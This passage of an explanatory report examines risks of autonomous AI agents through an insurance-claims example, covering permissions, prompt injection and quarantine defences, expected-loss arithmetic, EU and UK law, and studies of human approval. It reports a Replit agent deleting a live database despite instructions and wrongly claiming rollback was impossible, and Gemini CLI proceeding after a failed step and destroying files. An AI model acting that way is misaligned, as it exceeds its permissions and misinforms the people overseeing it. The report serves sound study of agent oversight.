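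One way to catch mistakes is to have another AI model read the whole run. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models of early 2026 this job, and even the best found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. A much smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better. When it picked the best of several attempts at each task, success on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This is promising for an insurer comparing five draft recommendations. It is less useful for live work, because the garage would receive every email the agent tried.

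Errors can also build up in the file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had 19 models repeatedly edit documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the best models of the time had damaged an average of 25% of the content. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors that nobody had flagged. The insurer can avoid much of this by keeping the driver's original documents where the agent can't edit them, so that a reviewer can compare the finished file with what the driver sent.

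### Permissions that accumulate

The invoice checker needs to open documents and write a note. The workflow agent also needs the policy database, the email account, the garage's booking system and the fraud team's queue. Someone at the insurer can justify each permission separately, but the agent holds them all at once.

Two permissions together can be riskier than either alone. An agent will not leak customers' bank details if it can read them but can't send messages, or if it can send email but can't see them. An agent with both permissions could leak them by attaching the wrong page to an email to the garage. Six tools make 15 pairs and ten make 45, so reviewing each new tool by itself soon stops being enough.

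Companies have long dealt with this by dividing duties between employees. The clerk who registers an invoice, for example, often can't approve it. A workflow agent that does both jobs may be given both logins, and then nobody is left to notice a false invoice. The insurer could keep the division by running two agents with separate accounts, or by leaving one job to a person.

Text from outside makes broad access more dangerous. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can't always tell them apart, so it may treat words in an email, a web page or an invoice as a new instruction. Engineers call this prompt injection. It would cause the invoice checker to write a bad note, but it could cause the workflow agent to send the file to the wrong team or disclose another customer's data. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for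 Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) warns that systems which combine untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in one loop can be insecure by design.

The best defences work even if the model doesn't recognise the trick. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* recommends a quarantine, in which agents that read untrusted material can't take high-privilege actions and other agents act on the information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping passwords and access keys outside the environment where the model's code runs, so an attacker can't get them by persuading the model to look for them.

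A quarantine can fail if the reading agent writes a free-text summary, because the summary may include the unwanted instruction. The insurer could allow through only a date, an amount, a registration number and the garage's reference, and have ordinary code check each of them. This would stop most instructions, but not a false amount, and it gives up some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

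### Close control at design, little afterwards

Breeze, a case study for Staufer and colleagues' index, shows how supervision can decrease once an agent starts work. This product from the business software company HubSpot lets customers build their own agents by filling in templates, without programming.

Like other business platforms in the index, Breeze has a lower autonomy level while an employee sets up an agent (L1 to L3) than while the agent runs. Once an event such as a database change triggers the agent, it runs at L5, where the user can only watch. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

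Some features of Breeze limit the damage. Its agents mainly work with a company's own databases and tools, and tool and user permissions restrict what they can do. HubSpot also had an outside firm test the product's security, but published neither the method nor the results.

At least three companies shape what a Breeze agent does. OpenAI develops the models, HubSpot provides the platform and selects the model automatically, and the customer writes the instructions and deploys the agent. HubSpot can't foresee every use. A customer could take a template for sorting enquiries and use it to sort complaints from people hurt in accidents. The customer can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, and say that neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

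It would be a mistake to give all the duties to whichever company is easiest to find. A more workable approach is to match each duty to what a company controls:

| Company | What it controls | What it can't easily see | Duties that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model and its updates | The tools and the business around the model | Test how the model uses tools and responds to hostile text, and announce changes |
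| Platform | The loop, templates, default settings and logs | What each customer will use the agent for | Set cautious defaults, record every step, and let customers stop a single agent |
| Deployer | Instructions, triggers, permissions and approvals | How the model was trained and why it chose a step | Test the whole process on its own cases, limit access, and put a named person in charge |

A deployer that can't inspect a model is still responsible for testing it. An insurer, for example, can test the finished agent on old claims without knowing the model's internals. Similarly, a platform that can't foresee every use can still ask what an agent is for before letting it start automatically. A review makes sense at that point because the user goes from directing the agent to watching it.

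Testing is hard for small deployers. A local broker with two employees won't read 300 complete claims, and even among Pan and colleagues' 20 teams, 75% worked without a formal set of test cases. A platform such as HubSpot could supply test cases and a safe copy of the system to run them on. The broker would still have to define a correct outcome, since HubSpot doesn't know which customers must get a phone call instead of an email.

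Companies still need to share information when fewer of them are involved. In the service described in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, while Anthropic provides the model and runs the loop. Anthropic logs every model call, tool call and result, so a run can be reconstructed afterwards. It also adjusts the loop as its models change. One older model hurried to finish when it was running out of space for text, so Anthropic added resets to the loop, which were unnecessary for a later model.

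Such adjustments are probably improvements on average, but they can change how an insurer's agent behaves without anyone at the insurer changing it. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. The insurer therefore needs notice of changes to the loop as well as to the model, and enough time to test the new version on old claims before it handles live ones. It should also keep its own copy of the log, including who switched off an approval and when, in case it changes platform or has to explain to a driver why her claim went to the fraud team.

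## Why are the stakes higher when an agent carries out its own decisions?

A workflow agent leaves the driver's claim ready for a decision. The insurer can then have an agent recommend to a claims handler what to pay, or give the same agent a payment tool and let it pay. As Staufer and colleagues point out, chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. Why the harm should also be larger is less obvious, since the model and its mistakes are the same in both cases.

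### The same mistakes, made faster

Suppose a British insurer runs two agents on one model, an adviser that recommends payments and an executor that makes them. Both handle small claims and get 0.5% of them wrong, at an average loss of £200. The executor makes 600 payments an hour. Adding detection time to the earlier sum for payment agents gives its expected loss:

actions per hour × error rate × loss per error × hours until detection × share that cannot be recovered

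If somebody notices the problem after four hours and the insurer gets half the money back, this comes to:

600 × 0.005 × £200 × 4 × ½ = £1,200

Now suppose that a handler pays 20 claims an hour on the adviser's recommendation without reading any of them. The expected loss over the same four hours is £40, even though the handler catches no mistakes. Errors cost an average of 50p per payment with either agent, so thirty equally careless handlers would lose the same £1,200 as the executor. The executor's decisions are no worse than the adviser's, but letting an agent carry out its own decisions removes the slowest part of the process, so more wrong payments go out before anyone notices.

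| Change to the executor | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | £1,200 |
| 6,000 payments an hour | £12,000 |
| Detection after 5 minutes | £25 |
| Detection after a weekend (60 hours) | £18,000 |
| Only 5% of the money is unrecoverable | £120 |
| None of the money is recoverable | £2,400 |
| A reviewer stops 80% of errors before payment | £240 |
| 6,000 payments an hour, a weekend, nothing recoverable | £360,000 |

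Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them by 80% reduces the loss as much as the reviewer does. An alarm that stops the agent after 48 minutes instead of four hours also brings the loss down to £240. The alarm may be much cheaper than human review, since reading 600 payments an hour at a minute each would take ten people. But it helps only with mistakes that show up quickly, such as duplicate payments. An overpriced bumper may go unnoticed until the annual audit.

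The factors also affect each other. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely the recipient has spent the money, so halving the detection time will usually cut the loss by more than half.

The error rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because software that normally gets 0.5% of payments wrong can suddenly get all of them wrong. If a faulty update makes the executor pay every £200 claim twice, the insurer loses £240,000 in four hours, even after recovering half of the duplicate payments. An insurer that considered only the usual error rate would badly underestimate the value of a limit on total payments.

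### What it means to undo something

The last factor in the formula is the hardest to estimate, because undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, a court can order a refund, and a company can restore a deleted file if it kept a copy. The insurer can reverse a wrong refusal in a minute, but that won't give the driver her job back if she has already lost it because she couldn't afford to repair her car.

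Designers can make many actions easier to undo, for example by keeping deleted files in a bin for thirty days or holding payments until the end of the day. If an agent pays a driver's insurance claim, a short delay barely inconveniences the driver and gives the insurer time to notice a mistake. This approach doesn't work for a share trade or an email to the wrong person, because the action is complete once it reaches somebody else.

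The formula's result also depends on whose losses it includes. If the executor overpays by £200, the insurer loses £200, but if it wrongly refuses to pay £200, the customer bears the loss and only the customer has a reason to complain. An insurer that counted only its own losses would conclude that its safest agent was the one that refused the most claims. A regulator should therefore ask for separate figures on overpayments and wrongful refusals.

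### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In a well-known case that predates today's AI agents, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital made trades faster than people could stop it. On 1 August 2012, it accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in about 45 minutes, which cost Knight more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how it happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

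Knight's router took each customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The failure built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg had a counter that told it to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
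3. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
4. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which had no way to tell that it had finished.

For 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

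Knight had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

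The staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

So the time in the formula should run until the agent stops. People at Knight noticed the problem early but couldn't stop it, and the firm ultimately lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

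Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 to address this kind of risk. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset limits, before they reach the market. Knight had such controls at earlier stages, but the SEC found that its router lacked adequate ones, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without considering what else could send wrong orders.

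An insurer can copy the idea fairly directly by putting ordinary code between the agent and the bank. The code can block a second payment on the same invoice and stop all payments when the hourly total passes a limit. Neither check depends on the quality of the model or on human monitoring.

### A folder that didn't exist

An AI agent can also go wrong by misreading the result of its own last step. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta published an account of losing a folder of experimental code to Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a computer. Gupta had asked it to move the files into a new folder. In Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and tried to move the files there one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote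 the one before. When the agent later looked for the files, it couldn't find them.

This account is one user's reconstruction, and the files weren't worth much. But the mechanism is simple, and the same mistake could destroy an insurer's claim records. The agent could have avoided it by checking that the folder existed. It could also have made the mistake harmless by copying the files and deleting the originals only after checking that the copies existed.

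Another incident that month ended better. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent's output stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. An agent's statement about whether its action can be reversed is therefore poor evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Both agents destroyed data without permission, and the outcomes differed because one user had a backup.

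### When software decides about a person

European law already restricts some decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing the driver's claim would almost certainly qualify, because her contract entitles her to the money.

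The article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as medical records.

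Germany has used the second exception for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows insurers to grant claims automatically, but they can automatically refuse only certain medical bills. This distinction is sensible because a customer who receives her money rarely needs protection from the decision. Allianz similarly sends potential rejections to experienced staff.

Article 22 can apply to an adviser even when a handler makes the final decision, because of a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman, who then didn't get a loan. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrets, and argued that the decision was the bank's.

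The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that people would otherwise have no protection. The agency would be exempt because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

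The fraud score described earlier could therefore count as a decision in the EU if handlers refuse nearly every driver with a high score, even though car insurance claims aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Companies may now generally let software alone make significant decisions about people, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the result.

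| Decision on a claim | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone refuses to pay for a bumper | Needs one of the three exceptions, plus safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
| Agent alone refuses an injury claim, using medical records | Needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Similar |
| Agent scores the driver, and a handler nearly always follows the score | The score can itself be the decision | Depends on whether the handler's involvement was meaningful |

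The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account. In practice, the two systems could often reach the same result in the last row, because a handler who always follows the score contributes little to the decision.

The British approach relies on correcting decisions afterwards, so it works best when a late correction can still undo most of the harm. A driver who gets £1,800 three weeks late has mostly recovered, but a right to contest the refusal will not bring back a job lost because the driver had no car for those weeks. Under the EU's approach, an insurer may have a person sign off on a decision just to avoid Article 22, which makes the driver wait longer without improving the decision.

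Both laws cover only decisions about people, so they would not apply if an agent overpaid a garage, traded shares or deleted a database of spare parts.

### When an agent commits its principal

An agent that carries out decisions can also bind its principal to a contract. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an action or responds to records without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the party it would bind.

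In an American version of the claim, the insurer's agent might offer $1,800 to settle and the driver's agent might accept. The insurer and the driver would probably then have a contract before either had read it. If the insurer's agent could only advise a human handler, a mistaken offer would be a draft that the handler could delete without asking the driver.

Under the same act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must act promptly and must not have benefited from the result. This protects a driver who types $180 instead of $1,800 into the insurer's form. It probably doesn't protect her if her own agent made the error, and it doesn't help the insurer.

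The insurer would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which mostly helps when the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. A court might well release it from an offer of $18,000 for a headlamp and a bumper, but would be less likely to release it from an offer of $2,100, which looks like a normal settlement. An agent's plausible errors may therefore be harder to undo in court than its absurd ones, and they are also harder to detect.

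The drafters of the 1999 act regarded an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. They also expected that programs might one day act more autonomously, and left courts room to adapt. A dispute over online shopping later centered on whether an agent is still just a tool.

### Agents in other companies' shops

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Perplexity chose not to have the agent identify itself to the websites it visited. Identification would have allowed Amazon to block it. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that agents which buy things for customers must operate transparently, and that Perplexity had no permission to enter its store with disguised agents.

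Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), described Perplexity's conduct as a trespass that used code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. In March 2026, a trial judge found Amazon likely to win and banned the agent from the shop while the case continued, but an appeals court soon put the ban on hold.

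On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. To break the federal law, Perplexity would have had to "access" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that it did, because Perplexity's servers directed an agent that acted autonomously. Perplexity compared the agent to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), held that the user accessed Amazon, with the agent's help. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

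The court read the law narrowly partly because it is mainly a criminal statute, and under Amazon's interpretation, customers might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break in. The judges also found only weak evidence that the agent harmed Amazon, for example by choosing worse prices for customers.

Smith limited the ruling to a temporary ban and the evidence presented so far. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the agent does, including for negligence or other civil wrongs, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely might itself gain access. Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept.

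Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. On the evening of 20 September, it started blocking Muse, a new shopping assistant from Meta. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

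*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the block in a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Constantin lists Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses Amazon's personalised pages. Meta had already stated that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Both companies have commercial motives, but a shop has a reasonable interest in knowing whether software is placing an order, at least so that it can detect software that keeps repeating the same order.

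For now, American hacking law gives Amazon little help against an agent like Comet, though its contracts with customers may help more. The same situation could arise if the driver sent her own agent to file the claim on the insurer's website. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she would be the one using the website, so she would be breaking its terms if they banned agents. If the agent accepted a poor settlement, the rules on electronic agents would probably bind her to it. Treating the agent as her tool lets her use it but leaves her with most of the risk, unless a court later holds its maker liable for a fault.

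### Bad advice, slow decisions and human error

One could object that this overstates the difference between advising and acting, since Air Canada's chatbot did harm through advice alone. Wrong advice can also be harder to trace than a wrong payment, which appears on a bank statement, because its effects are spread across the decisions of everyone who followed it.

The objection is largely correct about individual decisions. The formula can include it by adding one factor, the share of recommendations that people follow. That share is 100% for an executor, but the loss per decision is nearly the same for an adviser whose users follow it 95% of the time, which is why the court in SCHUFA considered reliance. Still, an executor isn't limited by how fast people can work, and no one has a chance to stop its choice before it takes effect. Advice that reaches a million people at once isn't limited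 by the speed of human work either, although each person can still ignore it.

A stronger objection is that people are slow and make mistakes too. The reviewer in the table saves the insurer £960 over four hours by cutting the expected loss from £1,200 to £240. But reading 2,400 payments at a minute each takes 40 hours, which costs £1,000 at £25 an hour. The insurer would lose money on the review even before counting the customers' wait. If it could recover none of the wrong payments, the review would save £1,920 and be worth doing.

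The comparison also depends on how often people make mistakes. If handlers who decide claims themselves get 1% wrong, replacing the executor with handlers doubles the number of errors. A company that requires human decisions without measuring its staff's error rate can't know whether it has made its customers safer.

Sometimes waiting causes the irreversible harm. Cars with automatic emergency braking don't ask the driver for approval, because the collision would happen first. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and made things worse, and an automatic stop would have helped them much more than another person at a screen. Stopping or postponing something is often easier to reverse than doing it, so it makes sense to let software halt payments on its own even where it isn't allowed to make them. This has exceptions, since a bank that wrongly freezes the driver's only card may leave her stranded at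 the garage.

For ordinary claims, it is reasonable to let the agent make small payments automatically and have a person review refusals. The decision is harder when acting and waiting can both do permanent damage, such as when a travel insurer's agent has to decide at three in the morning whether to approve emergency surgery abroad. The insurer then has to compare the agent's error rate with that of the tired employee on duty, and also account for the harm caused by the delay in waking someone up.

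## Does human approval work as a safeguard?

When an insurer has a claims handler approve its AI agent's decisions, the handler needs time to read each request, enough information to judge it, the competence to recognise a mistake, and the authority to refuse without getting into trouble for causing delays. The agent also has to request approval at the right moments, because wrong payments go out unseen if it asks too rarely, and the handler stops reading the requests if there are too many.

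Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An experienced handler with plenty of time still can't judge the request "Pay €1,800 to the garage?" without seeing the invoice.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The developer can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

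- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a handler who watches and can stop the agent may be enough. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

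The wording on automation bias is weak because overseers only have to be able to "remain aware" of it, which an on-screen warning could arguably achieve. It is also hard to check whether oversight is effective, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with this requirement. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but has to study the staff to learn whether they would press it.

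Like the other high-risk duties, Article 14 doesn't apply yet, and it won't cover car insurance claims.

### Experiments from the cockpit and the clinic

Psychologists measured automation bias long before people supervised language models. Linda Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, describes the classic experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

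The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. They estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors.

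The aid was still worth having. Students with it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, and students without it 83.7. The figures also allow a rough estimate of when it would stop being worth having. Each correct prompt raised the chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 52. The aid therefore helps on balance if it fails less than about 20% of the time:

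13 / (13 + 52) = 0.2

This assumes that people behave the same way at other failure rates and that all events matter equally, which isn't true of insurance claims.

Professional pilots have also acted on false prompts. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

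Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed, but not the number of events they missed. The awareness that Article 14 calls for therefore seems to reduce only one of these two kinds of error. The article's two-person rule may work better than the crews did because it requires separate confirmations, but both people will still start from the machine's answer.

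In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance either, though pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. An insurer that makes its handlers sign every approval is also imposing accountability, so it shouldn't expect the signatures to help much.

Expert reviewers catch more AI errors than novices do, but not enough to make their approval a reliable safeguard. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these results don't show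 how often radiologists would err in a real clinic.

In 2022 the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and used this kind of evidence to argue that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Before an agency puts an algorithm into service, Green wanted it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Green for the point that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight.

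### People supervising agents

The reason to refuse an agent's request may come from something the agent did many steps earlier. Suppose the insurer tells its agent to send the garage only the approved amount. The agent builds the attachment from the whole claim file, including a doctor's letter, and then asks whether it may send "approval.pdf" to the garage. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the insurer could approve the request without knowing that the attachment includes the letter.

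Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people catch this kind of problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them dangerous, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
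| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers better information cut the number of dangerous requests they approved by more than half. Most of the gain came from showing more facts, and the further gain from arranging them well is statistically uncertain. Even with the best display, reviewers approved a quarter of the dangerous requests, although they had good reason to stay alert because half of all requests were dangerous.

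Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked with the coding agent, and researchers replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. That may partly explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't as easily explain the decline during a session.

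The same article reports that Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Most commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something the user cares about.

Reviewers are also poor judges of their own work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers oversee a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence.

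A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. The programmers fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a flawless task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an agent that is nearly always right gets the least careful supervision.

A clearer display can even backfire. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's steps on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed (73% before, 77% after), and they were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. In an earlier round, people often justified a wrong approval by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers warn of an "illusion of accountability".

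Bad prompts also contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command and not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

### What one company's usage data show

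Experiments can't show how people behave in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of real interactions with its models, many of them in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
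| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

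However, most of these stops were ordinary collaboration, and only some could have prevented harm. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation.

The data do show that a product's default settings are a poor guide to how people supervise it. Experienced users gave no approvals in two of every five sessions. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work rather than a laboratory.

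The data can't show whether users read the prompts they approved, or whether they interrupted at the right moments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Users who reached 750 sessions may also differ from those who stopped after ten. Anthropic acknowledges that it studied only its own models and that its strongest findings concern programming. Another of its models classified the underlying data, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking that data by hand.

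Claims handlers may behave quite differently from programmers because they get much less feedback on their mistakes. The figures also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making automatic checks the default instead of approval prompts.

### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose the insurer's agent asks for approval 400 times a day, and a handler needs 30 seconds for each request:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

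That is nearly half a working day for one agent. A handler with only an hour has nine seconds for each request. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study spent 16 seconds on the plainest prompt and still approved most of the dangerous requests.

The insurer could instead require approval only for riskier requests, such as refusals, large payments and changes of bank details. Ordinary code would pick out, say, 40 of these a day, and the handler would spend two minutes on each. Or the insurer could let the agent act without approval while the handler watches for alarms, rechecks a sample and stops the agent if necessary.

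| Method | Handler's time per day | Harmful actions stopped in advance, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 5 |
| Approve by risk | 1 hour 20 minutes | About 57 |
| Monitor, with power to stop | Perhaps 45 minutes | Few or none, but a fault can't run all day |

The first row uses a catch rate of 5%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped late in a session. The second assumes that the 40 requests include three quarters of the harmful actions and that the handler stops 76% of those, as Hossain and colleagues' reviewers did with the best display. These rates come from different people doing different work, so the 57 could easily be 30. The ranking is more reliable. With the same catch rates, requiring approval only for risky actions would stop more harmful ones than requiring it for every action, unless the code failed to flag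 more than 93% of the harmful actions.

The main task is therefore choosing the 40. A short list may be possible, because only 0.8% of the sampled actions in Anthropic's February data appeared irreversible. At that rate, the insurer's agent would take about three irreversible actions a day. An insurer's share could be higher, since emails and refusals are a large part of its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in each prompt whether the user can undo the action, which would also help the handler know where to slow down.

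Monitoring is the cheapest option, but it suits only mistakes that show up quickly and are easy to reverse. It works for duplicate payments but not for wrongful refusals.

### Should a person approve every consequential step?

Mitchell and colleagues make a good case for keeping people involved while an agent runs. Agents are flexible by design, so nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and reviewing the final output is too late to stop an irreversible action. A handler may also know something that isn't in the file, such as that the driver rang yesterday to explain about the headlamp.

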